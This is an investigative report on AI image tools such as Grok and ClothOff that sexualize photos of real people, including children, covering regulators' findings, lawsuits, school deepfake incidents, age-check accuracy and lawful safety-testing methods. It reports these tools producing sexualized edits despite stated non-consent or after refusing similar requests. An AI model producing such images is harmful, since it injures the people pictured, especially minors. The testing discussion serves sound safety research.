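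In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when told that the subjects did not consent, according to NDTV. The reporters tested consent rather than age, but their finding shows that stating the lack of consent in the request, which requires no image analysis to detect, was not enough to make Grok refuse.

X was also slow to remove images that were already public. On 15 January, 29 of CCDH's 101 images of apparent children were still available on X, and some images remained at their direct web addresses after X had taken down the posts, according to Engadget.

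### The Canadian findings and the companies' reply

The Commissioner found that X and xAI had broken Canadian law in two ways. They had not obtained valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualized deepfakes, and a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate. The companies replied that users are primarily responsible for what they generate, and that it is the user who collects and uses the information. They also argued that people used the tool for personal and artistic purposes. The Commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

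The Commissioner accepted that checking everyone's consent might be impractical on a general-purpose platform. But X and xAI had created that difficulty, and if they couldn't verify consent, they needed safeguards strong enough to prevent sexualized deepfakes altogether. This reasoning supports refusing such edits for everyone. Age estimation has no special role in it, because an adult's apparent age doesn't show whether she consented.

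X said the January measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but it didn't give the baseline figure. The Commissioner noted that people could still generate and share sexualized deepfakes on the platform. xAI gave no figures showing that its measures had worked on the app and website.

Before the final report appeared in June, xAI said it had also become better at recognizing requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting images of minors, had updated its real-time monitoring, and was testing a system that considers the context of a request. The Commissioner called these steps encouraging but concluded that the companies had not shown that the safeguards were effective, and left the complaint unresolved.

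The Commissioner had also recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused, saying their new measures made a suspension unnecessary, but they agreed to annual audits by an independent third party and to quarterly reports with statistics.

### Whether age judgment improved

The public evidence doesn't show that the January fix improved Grok's ability to recognize children. The January restrictions, as xAI described them, depend on who is asking and what the edit would do, so they apply equally to photos of adults and children. xAI also said it had refined its content classifiers but didn't say whether any of them judged age. A general block would likely reduce sexualized images even if Grok's ability to judge age hadn't changed.

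The later claim to "better detect images of minors" is the only direct reference to an improvement of this kind. It could mean checking the photo before the edit, checking the result afterwards, or scanning images already on the platform. xAI gave no cut-off age, miss rate or false refusal rate. When the Commissioner asked for a breakdown of harmful deepfakes into minors and adults, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one for the app and website. Part of the difficulty may have been identifying which images were non-consensual. But if xAI had reliably recorded an age judgment with every edit, it should have been able to give at least a rough split.

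Outside researchers could look for better recognition of children by checking whether they make up a smaller share of Grok's sexualized images than before. In CCDH's sample, about one in 129 sexualized images appeared to show a child. A block that worked equally well for everyone would reduce the total but leave that share roughly unchanged, whereas better recognition of children should lower it. Nobody appears to have published a later figure. The comparison would also need a large sample. If 10% of 20,000 new images were sexualized, only about 16 would be expected to show children at the old rate, too few to distinguish a modest improvement from chance.

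Virginia sued the companies in November 2026. According to AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode’ lawsuit against Elon Musk’s businesses*, the state alleges that Grok's published instructions told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply someone underage. Both words can describe adults, since people call adult women girls and some teenagers are 18 or 19, but most of the teenage years come before 18. A cautious tool would treat either word as a reason to look harder at the photo, and an instruction to read it charitably makes closer scrutiny less likely in uncertain cases.

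According to IBTimes UK, Virginia also says its investigators found that Grok sometimes blocked an edit and then carried out a substantially similar one, and that it never prompted users to say whether a photo showed a real person or whether that person had agreed. The inconsistency suggests that the wording of the request still decided many cases, since a refusal based on the photo should have applied to both requests. These are one side's claims in an undecided case, and it is unclear from the accounts of them whether the investigators tested any photo of an apparent minor.

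### Photos of identified children

In some of the lawsuits, a court can establish how old the people pictured were from their birth dates and the dates of the photos. On 16 March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California. They allege that a Grok user turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge, and they want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images.

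The plaintiffs' case could reveal more about the safeguards than the large counts do. The plaintiffs can identify the photos the user altered, and the court can ask whether xAI's software assessed the children's ages and what the result was. If the result was that they looked 18, that would not help xAI much, because older teenagers often look like adults and the company could have refused the edits for everyone.

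Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, reported in early January that Grok users had made sexualized images from her photos, including one taken when she was a child. She sued xAI in New York on 15 January. Screening has to treat her childhood photo as a photo of a child, although she is now an adult. A block on sexualizing any real person would cover both that photo and her adult ones.

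### The position in late 2026

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over Grok's images, under their consumer protection laws. Both accuse the companies of failing to include adequate safeguards and misleading the public about Grok's safety. Virginia says that limiting the image tools to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". The company told AP that sexual content involving minors has no place in Grok and that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool.

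More than a dozen suits by individuals are also under way, according to NDTV, some over images of the plaintiffs as minors. SpaceX is suing at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and later that month 35 attorneys general demanded further action from xAI, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). In Britain, the MP Jess Asato has sued over sexualized images of her. In its defence, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated content can't breach anyone's right to privacy.

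Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and had not reached a decision by mid-October. By then it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, with a focus on illegal content and on how the platform handles reports and complaints, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. X had also stopped users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content on the standalone Grok service, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). Because that restriction depends on the user's location, it does not protect a British child if someone in another country edits her photo.

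The European Commission announced its own investigation in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the investigation as an open test of the law. A separate European ban on nudification tools took effect that week. Irish and British data protection authorities are also investigating. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk did not attend a hearing they had summoned him to in April. Irish police had 244 investigations related to Grok by early March, about half concerning child sexual abuse material.

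Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks, after xAI promised or introduced new safeguards. None of the three countries is known to have published a test of whether those safeguards recognized children. Such a figure is most likely to appear in the quarterly statistics promised to the Canadian Commissioner, if xAI measures it and the Commissioner publishes it.

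## School incidents and nudify services that claim to block minors

Unlike Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that people misused for nudification, ClothOff offers little else. It markets itself as a way to "undress anyone", according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5, but its operators claim that it doesn't work on children. When CBS News examined the website, the terms barred pictures of anyone under 18, and a notice said that "processing of minors is impossible". A man who called himself Elias and claimed to speak for ClothOff gave the magazine Der Spiegel a similar assurance, according to *Nudify app’s plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*. ClothOff made its strongest claims in a statement to an American broadcaster, which Indicator quotes. It called making CSAM with the service "technically impossible" and claimed to block "any attempt to generate videos or images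 involving minors or non-consenting individuals".

The service can't fully keep that promise, because nothing in a photo shows whether the person in it has consented. Software could block every non-consenting person only by rejecting every photo. An age check can try to block minors, but even the best estimators take some 17-year-olds for adults. The service doesn't explain in any of these statements how it recognizes a minor or what cut-off age it uses. CBS News found that it didn't verify the ages of its visitors, who only had to click "accept".

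### The New Jersey complaint

In October 2025, a 17-year-old girl from New Jersey and her parents sued AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a company registered in the British Virgin Islands that they say is behind ClothOff. They allege that a classmate used ClothOff in 2023 to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a nude image. She was 14 when she posted the photo, and the altered version kept her real face, Fox News reports. The family also claims that ClothOff lacks the safeguards needed to prevent CSAM, according to *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (Mealey's, 2025).

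These are allegations, and the evidence for them varies. Boys at the girl's school almost certainly made such images. *Teen sues ClothOff developer over fake nude images* (midian182), citing the Wall Street Journal, identifies the school as Westfield High School, where several girls discovered fake nudes based on their social media photos. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) reports that the school district opened an investigation, consulted the police and provided group counselling. But the district's response doesn't establish which tool the boys used, or whether that tool checked anyone's age.

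The classmate could presumably answer both questions. The girl's lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that she had first sued users of the service, partly to learn what had happened and which images they had used. Because that case includes claims under federal child pornography law, people invoked their right against self-incrimination, and getting information from anyone became very hard.

The family is seeking damages and a court order requiring the company to delete the images, stop using them to train AI and take the tool off the internet. The suit also names two people in Minsk, Belarus, as ClothOff's developers. One of them had earlier denied any connection with the app to The Guardian by phone. Telegram, a messaging service whose bots gave access to ClothOff, is a nominal defendant, according to India Weekly.

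Public accounts of the case describe no ruling on these claims. The defendants have been hard to find, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*. If they never appear, the family could ask for a default judgment, which might order the service to close without anyone having examined its software. A contested case would reveal more about the software. The complaint alleges that several other nudify services run on ClothOff's system, so evidence about its age check, or the lack of one, could apply to those services too.

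According to the earlier complaint against the classmate, as described in the AI Incident Database, the girl's parents first heard of the images when the Westfield school contacted them on 20 October 2023. They cooperated with a police investigation, but prosecutors charged none of the boys. Fortune (2023) reported that New Jersey was still considering a bill on sexual deepfakes that December. The state did not make it a crime to create or share them until 2025. Francesca Mani, another Westfield victim who was also 14, has campaigned for new laws. Her family is not part of the ClothOff suit.

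### Almendralejo

In September 2023, parents in the Spanish town of Almendralejo reported that fake nude pictures of their daughters were circulating in two WhatsApp groups. The pictures showed 20 girls, mainly aged 12 to 15, according to The Olive Press (2024). The New Jersey complaint counts 21 girls aged 11 to 17 and alleges that boys used ClothOff. *Revealed* (Safi, Atack and Kelly, 2024), an investigation of ClothOff, describes a 14-year-old in the Almendralejo case who showed her mother an explicit picture of herself. The mother, a gynaecologist, said she would have believed it was real if she hadn't known her daughter's body.

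In 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz gave 15 boys a year's probation for 20 counts of creating child abuse material and 20 of offences against their victims' moral integrity. The Independent's *Spain court sentences 15 schoolchildren for spreading AI-generated naked images of classmates* reports that the court found the boys had taken the girls' faces from their social media profiles and used AI applications to put them on naked bodies. The finding concerns the boys' conduct. The court's published statement refers only to "artificial intelligence applications", and the accounts of the case mention no photo that an application refused.

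Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, also examined the ClothOff website. In March 2024 it could not find full details of who had registered the web address, and the site's privacy policy gave a contact email but did not identify who was responsible for people's data. The agency also noted that someone could retrieve a finished nude image after clearing the browser's cookies and cache, so the service had presumably kept the image on its own servers, where it could have checked it again. In November 2025 the agency fined the young people who had made and spread the Almendralejo images, Spain's first penalty for AI-made sexual content involving minors, according to OECD's *Spain Fines Minors for AI-Generated Sexual Images of Adolescents* (2025).

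### Hingham

In January 2025, the parents of a girl at Hingham Middle School in Massachusetts learned that a boy had made nude images of her and another pupil. The girl was 14, according to her mother's opinion piece, *Hingham* (Mancini, 2026). *Hingham mother speaks out over nude deepfake shared of her daughter* (Treffeisen, 2025) reports that the boy admitted it in a text message and later told investigators which website he had used. The article doesn't name the website, say where the original photo came from, or mention any refusal by the website.

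The mother complained under Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education. In April the school district called the conduct "inappropriate and hurtful" but found insufficient evidence that it had happened in its schools, and in June it rejected her appeal. The mother told Boston 25 News that pupils had shared the image in the hallways during school hours. The boy received no formal discipline. According to Mancini, the town's school committee confirmed a year later that it had made no policy changes specific to deepfakes.

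Getting the image off the internet was difficult too. The police advised the mother to upload it to a website that specializes in removing deepfakes, but federal law prevented them from sending her an electronic copy because it showed a naked minor. They gave her a black-and-white printout instead, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. If the website the boy used had refused the photo, the family would have been spared this, though he might have tried another.

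### Radnor and other Pennsylvania schools

On 2 December 2025, five girls in their first year at Radnor High School, near Philadelphia, heard that a male classmate had made sexual videos of them. Pupils in that year are usually 14 or 15. The school district later said that a student had used "publicly available" photos with an app that makes people in pictures appear to move and dance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026).

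The app came from Apple's App Store, according to 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*. The boy messaged friends that he had spent 250 on it, presumably dollars. Parents said the police told them he had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis. The girls had heard that the videos were more explicit, but neither they nor their parents ever saw them. The boy had deleted the app, and the police said they had not subpoenaed the company behind it, so outsiders can't confirm what the app produced or whether it refused any of the photos.

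The school district told families in mid-January that law enforcement had received no evidence of anything inappropriate. A week later, police announced they had charged a juvenile with harassment over the possible use of AI to make sexualized images of "numerous juveniles". In March, Radnor parents asked the governor for statewide standards on how schools should respond to deepfakes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

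Police investigating a March 2025 incident in the nearby Council Rock district subpoenaed the messaging app Snapchat, which let them recover images and discover that a second boy was involved. Parents say that there were 11 victims, that the school waited five days before calling the police, and that a juvenile court found both boys responsible. Snapchat's records can show only what the boys shared, so learning what the nudify tool accepted and refused would require records from its operator.

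The largest of the Pennsylvania cases involved the private Lancaster Country Day School. Two boys, both 14 at the time, admitted making about 350 images of at least 59 girls under 18, according to CBS News' *Pennsylvania teenagers get probation after using AI to create fake nudes*. They took pictures from yearbooks, school photos, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime calls and combined them with sexual images of adults. One boy's lawyers say he helped gather the originals but never used the AI generator.

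In March 2026 a judge put both boys on probation and ordered 60 hours of community service and restitution. More than a dozen parents and their daughters have sued the school and several AI companies. According to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*, the companies are unnamed, which suggests that the families don't yet know whose software the boys used.

### How hard these photos are for an age check

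Most of the girls whose ages are public were about 14. A 14-year-old is easier to recognize as a minor than a 17-year-old, but a tool with a cut-off of 18 would still pass one as an adult 13% of the time if its errors followed the bell curve used earlier. With a cut-off of 25, the middle algorithm in the American government's tests passed 1.5% of 14-year-olds, and the weakest passed about a quarter. Nearly all the victims in these cases are girls, for whom such errors are usually more common.

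Some of the photos the boys used would be harder to judge than the official photos in those tests. A still from a video call may be blurred, and a girl may have chosen a photo of herself for Instagram because she looks older in it.

Suppose the two Lancaster boys had faced a check that missed 1.5% of 14-year-olds, and that all 59 girls were 14. With one photo of each girl, the check would have missed about one girl on average, with a 59% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.985⁵⁹). The boys made about 350 images and may have used poorer photos, so the check would probably have missed more girls, but it would still have protected most of them. Age estimation is too inaccurate to prevent all abuse of teenagers, but its errors don't explain how boys could get images of dozens of girls this young.

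In both Almendralejo and Lancaster, the boys put girls' faces on other people's bodies, so an age check would also have had to rely on the face alone.

### Why a nudify service has little reason to refuse

A better explanation for so many images is that some services don't check ages or don't act on the result. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organization that works against online abuse, tested a number of nudify websites with AI-generated pictures of nonexistent people, including minors who looked about 14 and about 6. A few sites responded that the service was not suitable for such photos, but most accepted the pictures and produced nudes. Nudify services can therefore refuse such photos, and age software can easily tell a six-year-old from an adult, so most of these sites apparently chose not to refuse.

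ClothOff charged from $2 to $40 after a free first image, according to CBS News, and an age check would cost a tiny fraction of that. The main cost would be lost sales, much of it from photos of young adults, because a high age cut-off can reject most of those too. A general photo editor loses little by refusing to make sexualizing edits to such photos, but a nudify service sells nothing else, so every refusal turns away a customer.

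Refusing minors' photos would also turn away users who are minors, since they often target classmates. The Radnor boy's messages suggest that some of these users pay well. Because the first image is free, a pupil who wants one picture of one classmate may never have to enter payment details that could identify him.

A legitimate company would weigh these sales against the risk of prosecution, lawsuits and a ruined reputation. ClothOff's operators have reduced that risk by hiding. The Guardian traced ClothOff payments to a London company that claimed to sell products for architectural and industrial design, and concluded that the company was probably a front. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that a network of sites including ClothOff disguised its activities from payment and online services that ban such content.

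Those payment services still have some power over a nudify site, as do the companies that host it. Indicator studied 85 nudify websites and found signs that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that Google's sign-in worked on 53. A site that openly accepted photos of children would risk losing this support, so its operators have a reason to claim that they block minors. They also have some reason to do it, but making the claim is much easier. The bad publicity has not obviously hurt ClothOff. According to Indicator, its main website had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, the month of the lawsuit, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

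### What the incidents can show about a claimed block

The New Jersey complaint alleges that ClothOff processed photos of at least one 14-year-old and, in Almendralejo, of about 20 more girls. If either allegation is true, ClothOff's claim that it could never make nude images of minors is false. But both incidents took place in 2023, and ClothOff's claims come from later reports. It is unclear whether the website already promised to block minors in 2023 or the operators added a check afterwards, so neither incident can show that a check introduced by 2025 didn't work.

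Incidents also can't provide a miss rate, because a refused upload produces no picture and therefore no victim or police file. An incident with 20 victims could mean that the boys uploaded photos of 20 girls and the tool accepted every one, or that they uploaded photos of 2,000 girls and it refused 99%.

School cases somewhat narrow the range of plausible miss rates, because boys mostly target girls they know. A check that missed 1.5% of 14-year-olds would have to screen about 1,300 girls, with one photo each, to let 20 through, while a check that missed a quarter would have to screen only about 80. Both numbers would be lower if the boys tried several photos of each girl. Still, if one tool made all the images, 20 victims among the classmates and friends of 15 boys are much more likely with a poor check, or none, than with a good one.

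That condition may not hold, since a boy can try another tool if the first one refuses. Investigators will then find only the tool that produced the image, so school incidents will tend to involve the most permissive services even if many others refuse. Victims can also be wrong about which tool was used. The three Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI over Grok later added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's image generator (Michigan Public, 2026).

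Many successful edits never become known. One mother in Almendralejo said that girls had been "afraid to tell and be blamed for it", according to Irish Legal News' *Spain*. In Radnor, the girls knew about the videos only because other boys talked. If a boy makes a picture and shows it to nobody, the girl won't know it exists.

### How common nudification is among pupils

Known incidents are widespread, at least in the United States. A 2024 lawsuit by the San Francisco City Attorney against nudify websites cites press reports of AI-made images of pupils in Los Angeles, Laguna Beach and Issaquah, near Seattle. In Iowa, a group of boys targeted about 50 students, according to Mint. In 2026, New Jersey police charged a 17-year-old. According to a local newspaper, the teenager had made and distributed fake nudes of 32 girls, some of them at Montgomery High School (New Jersey 101.5's *Shock in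 Somerset County as teen creates fake nude images of classmates*). These are only cases where someone discovered and reported the images, so they don't show what share of pupils is affected.

Surveys can include pupils who never told a school or the police. Mint reports that in a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had created at least one image with nudification tools. A third said that someone had created and shared a nude image of them without their permission. Chad Steel, the digital forensics researcher who led the study, said the share using the tools was "way higher than I thought it would be".

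Chance alone can't explain figures this high, since the margin of error for a random sample of 557 would be about four percentage points. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because teenagers who had used or heard of nudify tools may have been more willing to answer questions about them.

Someone who has "created at least one image" may have edited a photo of themselves, a celebrity or a classmate, which are very different acts. Mint's wording of the second result refers to a "nude image" without specifying that AI made it, so some respondents may have been thinking of a real photo that somebody shared.

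If the second result held in a school of 1,000 pupils, roughly the size of Radnor, more than 300 would know that someone had made and shared a nude image of them. The Lancaster case, which led to criminal charges, involved at least 59 victims. Underreporting could explain much of the gap, but it would have to be enormous to explain all of it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow who has researched AI-made CSAM, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in February 2026 that the problem "isn't something that is epidemic levels in schools just yet". The survey is stronger evidence that many teenagers can get these tools to work than that a third of them are victims.

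The George Mason survey also bears on the promises that nudify services make about their users. ClothOff requires visitors to be adults, but the survey respondents who said they had made such images were teenagers. Any age limits on the tools they used didn't stop them. A future survey could also ask pupils who have tried a nudify tool whether it ever refused a photo, and roughly how old the person in the photo was. Some would lie or decline to answer because they would be admitting to a possible crime, but the answers would include blocked attempts, which police files leave out.

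## Testing whether the checks work without making illegal images

Uploading a child's photo and asking the tool to undress the child would test the age check directly, but it may create CSAM if the check fails. Deleting the picture afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Mai and colleagues list creation as an offence in itself, both in England and Wales and under American federal law.

Testing a check on more photos measures its miss rate more precisely, but could also produce more abusive images. If a check misses 1.5% of 14-year-olds, a test with 1,000 photos of them would let about 15 through, and each would produce an abusive image unless a later safeguard stopped the edit. A test with 50 photos would carry less risk, but even if the check refused all of them, its true miss rate could still plausibly be almost 6%.

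Offlimits, the Dutch organization whose test appears in the previous section, used AI-generated pictures of children who don't exist. This spares real children but still carries legal risk. The law in England and Wales covers photorealistic AI-made images of children, and American federal law covers synthetic images at least when they are obscene.

### Tests with pictures of adults

Most testers have used pictures of adults rather than children. The most detailed tests come from the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that investigates technology companies. For *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026, its researchers searched the Apple and Google app stores and tried dozens of apps on AI-generated pictures of women. They asked image and video generators to undress a clothed woman, and checked whether face-swap apps would put her face on a nude body. They also counted apps that put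 her in a bikini or other minimal clothing.

The researchers used only free features. If an app had none, they judged it by the templates on its home screen, so the count includes some apps whose output they never tested. They identified 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores.

The January report gives no success rate because it omits how many of the tested apps failed to undress anyone. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, published in April, includes a success rate. Its researchers entered seven search terms in each store from new accounts and tried the first ten apps each search returned. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026) describes a third investigation, which followed in October.

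Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, ran the test of 155 face-swap services mentioned earlier. Mai and colleagues, who cite it, don't say whose faces they used. The table also includes a test that CBS News published in August.

| Test (2026) | People in the pictures | Tools that undressed them |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January | AI-generated women | 47 apps on Apple's store, 55 on Google's |
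| Tech Transparency Project, April | AI-generated women | 18 of 46 Apple apps (39%), 20 of 49 Google apps (41%) |
| CBS News, August | Reportedly AI-generated adults | Reportedly 19 of 70 apps (27%) |
| Tech Transparency Project, October, via IBTimes UK | AI-generated women | 135 apps across four accounts |
| Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, via Mai and colleagues | Not specified | About 70% of 155 face-swap services |

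A test with pictures of adults shows whether a tool undresses people, but not whether it recognizes children. A tool that reliably refuses to undress any woman will probably refuse to undress a girl too, because the refusal doesn't depend on age. If the tool does undress women, the test doesn't show whether it has an age check or how well that check works.

Some of the other 60% of apps in the April figures had no free feature that the researchers could test, so they can't all be counted as refusals. The face-swap study comes closer to measuring a refusal rate, but the nude body in the other picture may have triggered a safeguard without any check of age.

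One success is enough to show that an app can undress someone in a photo, but one refusal is weak evidence that it can't. If an app refuses half of such requests at random, a tester who tries it once has an even chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe.

### What individual results add

Some of the apps detected the problem but produced the image anyway. In January, one dress-up app blurred its result and warned of adult content, then let the researchers view the picture. Its output check had worked, but the app didn't block the image, so a test of the detector alone would have missed the failure. The developer later said an update had strengthened detection in both uploaded and finished images.

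Results also differed between versions of the same product. One app's Android version produced a nude video of a woman, while its iPhone version blocked the request but still produced a video of her in a bikini. By April, two apps that had produced nudity in January would only show women in bikinis. A test result applies only to the version tested and the date of the test.

In its April test, after the January restrictions on Grok, the Tech Transparency Project also found that Grok's own iPhone and Android apps blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded pictures. But another company's app, which used Grok to generate images, produced a picture of a woman naked from the waist up. The app's developer said he hadn't known that Grok could do this and that he had tightened the app's moderation settings. Testing a model only through its maker's own app can therefore miss what the model does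 in other products.

### Apple's objection to the definition

Apple disputed the October count. According to IBTimes UK, its spokesperson told reporters that some of the apps were mainstream editors with legitimate functions and couldn't make nude images. Digital Trends' *Think parental controls keep kids away from nudify apps?* (2026) reports that Apple doesn't regard putting someone in a bikini or lingerie as nudification.

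Apple is right that 135 is not a count of apps that make nudes. Separate totals for nudity, underwear and swimwear would have been more useful. For a photo of a child, however, the project's broader definition is better, because putting a clothed girl in a bikini also undresses her.

The project used only images of adults, so its results can't show whether the apps that Apple defended would have refused to make the same edit to an image of a child.

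### The user's age and the age of the person pictured

In the October investigation, the researchers registered two Apple and two Google accounts as belonging to 13-year-old boys and turned on parental controls for one account on each platform. They then tried the apps on pictures of women, so they tested whether a child could get a nudify app but not whether an app would undress a child in a picture.

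The supervised Apple account could reach 24 of the apps, and the supervised Google account could reach 51. The unrestricted Google account reached only 47, according to Digital Trends. Google's restricted search hid apps with adult ratings, but not those that developers had marked as suitable for younger users. One face-swap app that could make nude images was rated for ages four and over. Its developer said it had since submitted a version rated 18-plus and added checks against nudification.

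The researchers acted as permissive parents, approving downloads if the app's rating suited a 13-year-old. The results therefore apply to children whose parents trust the ratings and don't show what a child could install without approval. Neither platform notified the parent when the researchers later bought premium subscriptions. Apple said it should have asked for approval and was investigating.

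An app can also check its user's age itself. In April, one app asked the researchers to confirm that they were over 18 before it undressed the woman in the picture. An adult could pass this or any other check on the user and then upload a photo of a six-year-old.

Of these tests, only Offlimits' is known to have used pictures of people who looked under 18, so its finding that most of the nudify sites it tried accepted them is more relevant to age checks than the larger counts. But it covered dedicated websites, so it doesn't show how general photo editors in the app stores handle a child's picture.

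### How the app stores responded

Apple and Google mostly removed apps after outsiders had reported them. In January, Google removed 31 apps and Apple said it had removed 28, though the project counted 27. After the April report, Apple removed 15 and Google removed seven. Google told the project it investigates violations when people report them.

Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) reports that in July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 more nudify apps within 28 days, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's. Apple said it had removed three and begun closing the developers' accounts. Google said it had already deleted hundreds of apps with nudification features.

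Removing an app from the store stops new downloads but may not disable copies already installed. By 28 September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps in the October investigation and Google had removed six, but all of them still worked on the researchers' phones. The mother of a girl in the Radnor case told The Guardian that an app she had examined also kept working after Apple removed it, and that her paid subscription continued.

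Apple changed its developer rules on 16 October, three days before the project published its findings. According to TuttoTech's *Apple cambia le regole dell'App Store* (2026), the revised section on user-generated content explicitly covers apps that create or generate material with AI, and mentions non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) for the first time. Developers must filter objectionable content, provide a way to report it, respond quickly and cut off users who post it. Digital Trends' *Apple is tightening App Store rules* describes the change as an extension of existing rules, since Apple says it never allowed nudification apps.

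Apple also strengthened its ban on hidden features. A developer who conceals one, for example by disguising the code, can lose the app and the developer account. Engadget's *Apple updates App Store rules* says this applies to apps that misrepresent their purpose during review and turn out to have nudification features. A reviewer testing an app before release can't try a feature that the developer turns on later, and the rule addresses this weakness. TuttoTech notes that it is unclear how strictly Apple will search for hidden features, or whether automated tools will mistake ordinary code compression for concealment.

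Press accounts of the new rules mention no minimum accuracy for the filters and no requirement to judge the age of people in uploaded photos. Apple's reviewers face the same legal problem as outside testers if they try an app on a child's picture, but they could ask the developer for the age check's cut-off age and its miss rate on ordinary photos.

### Who may test lawfully

The United States has no legal exemption for testing whether an AI system can produce CSAM, according to Mai and colleagues. American researchers therefore have a strong reason to use adult subjects, even when their research is mainly about children.

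Britain has passed a law that should eventually allow direct tests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that, before the law, testers committed an offence if they accidentally created criminal images. Holyrood's *UK government introduces law to tackle AI child abuse images* says developers testing the safety of their own models faced the same risk. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concluded that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or confirm that a fix had worked.

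Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides for a "technology testing defence". An earlier draft of the law allowed only tests for child sexual abuse material. In *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, a minister's letter about the change, Hanson says the government extended the defence to AI advice on grooming, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. According to the government's memorandum, the clause as it stood in November 2025 covered tests of whether someone had made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether people could use it to do so. Testing an ordinary photo editor that might undress a child in a photo would seem to qualify, even though nobody designed the editor for abuse.

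This scheme protects a tester only after Parliament approves regulations creating the defence and a government minister then authorizes that particular tester. The minister can attach conditions and withdraw permission, and the regulations may make breaking those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Internet Watch Foundation expected that it, AI developers and other child protection organizations could qualify. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department wanted the defence to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland too.

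Mai and colleagues reported in November 2026 that section 111, which provides for the defence, had commenced but was "not yet operational". Commencement seems to have given ministers the power to set up the scheme, without yet protecting anyone who runs a test.

Testers who have permission still have to decide what to do with their findings. Security researchers who discover a flaw usually tell the company and delay publication until it has fixed the problem. Mai and colleagues point out that this works badly with nudify services, which profit from the abilities researchers want to stop and could use a private warning to avoid detection. Publishing the details of a weakness could also help abusers. Private disclosure still seems sensible for a general photo editor whose developer wants to fix the check.

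### Testing the age detector on harmless photos

A company can test its age software separately from the editor, using ordinary photos of clothed children whose ages it knows, so that a mistake produces only a wrong answer and not an illegal image. NIST's evaluations and OpenAI's test of its 2025 upload classifier work this way. With parents' consent, the company could collect enough photos to measure the miss rate separately for 14-year-old girls, or for blurred stills from video calls.

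This doesn't show whether the product uses the detector's result. The company may have set the cut-off too low or failed to connect the detector to one of its editing functions. The product may also ignore the result, as the dress-up app did with its own nudity warning.

An outsider can test the detector inside a finished product only if they can tell whether it classified the person in a photo as a child. If a tool bans all edits of children's photos, a tester can request a new background and count the refusals. The decision table proposed earlier allows that edit for everyone, which is better for families but hides the classification. A developer could give approved testers access to it. Testers shouldn't upload a real child's photo to a nudify service, even with a harmless request, because its operators would then have the photo.

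Some researchers use other stand-ins for CSAM, such as adult nudity or harmless pictures of children. Mai and colleagues warn that good results on these may not carry over to real abuse, and that researchers could overstate their success or miss important failures. A tool might recognize children in ordinary photos and refuse to undress adults, yet fail to block a request to undress a child. Using a young-looking adult in a live test is also legally risky, because the law may treat the resulting image according to how old the person appears.

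### Running the filter with image generation disconnected

A developer could test the age check and the request together by submitting a child's photo with a forbidden request to a copy of the real system that has the image model disconnected. Where the system would normally start the edit, it would only record "allowed". In the earlier example with 1,000 photos, the test would produce 15 log entries instead of 15 potentially abusive images.

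In principle, this is the best substitute for a direct test of the input-side check. It would show whether the software detected the child, classified the request correctly and applied the right rule. A tester could repeat it after every update and vary the wording or the child's age. The developer should still get legal advice, since removing the image may not resolve every legal question about the request itself.

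The method doesn't test anything that depends on a finished picture. The image model might have produced a harmless image, or an output check might have blocked the result, so the full product could be safer than the test suggests. Multi-step edits are also difficult to test, because each later step needs the picture from the one before. An organization that may lawfully hold confirmed abuse images could run the output check on those, but they may differ from what this editor would produce.

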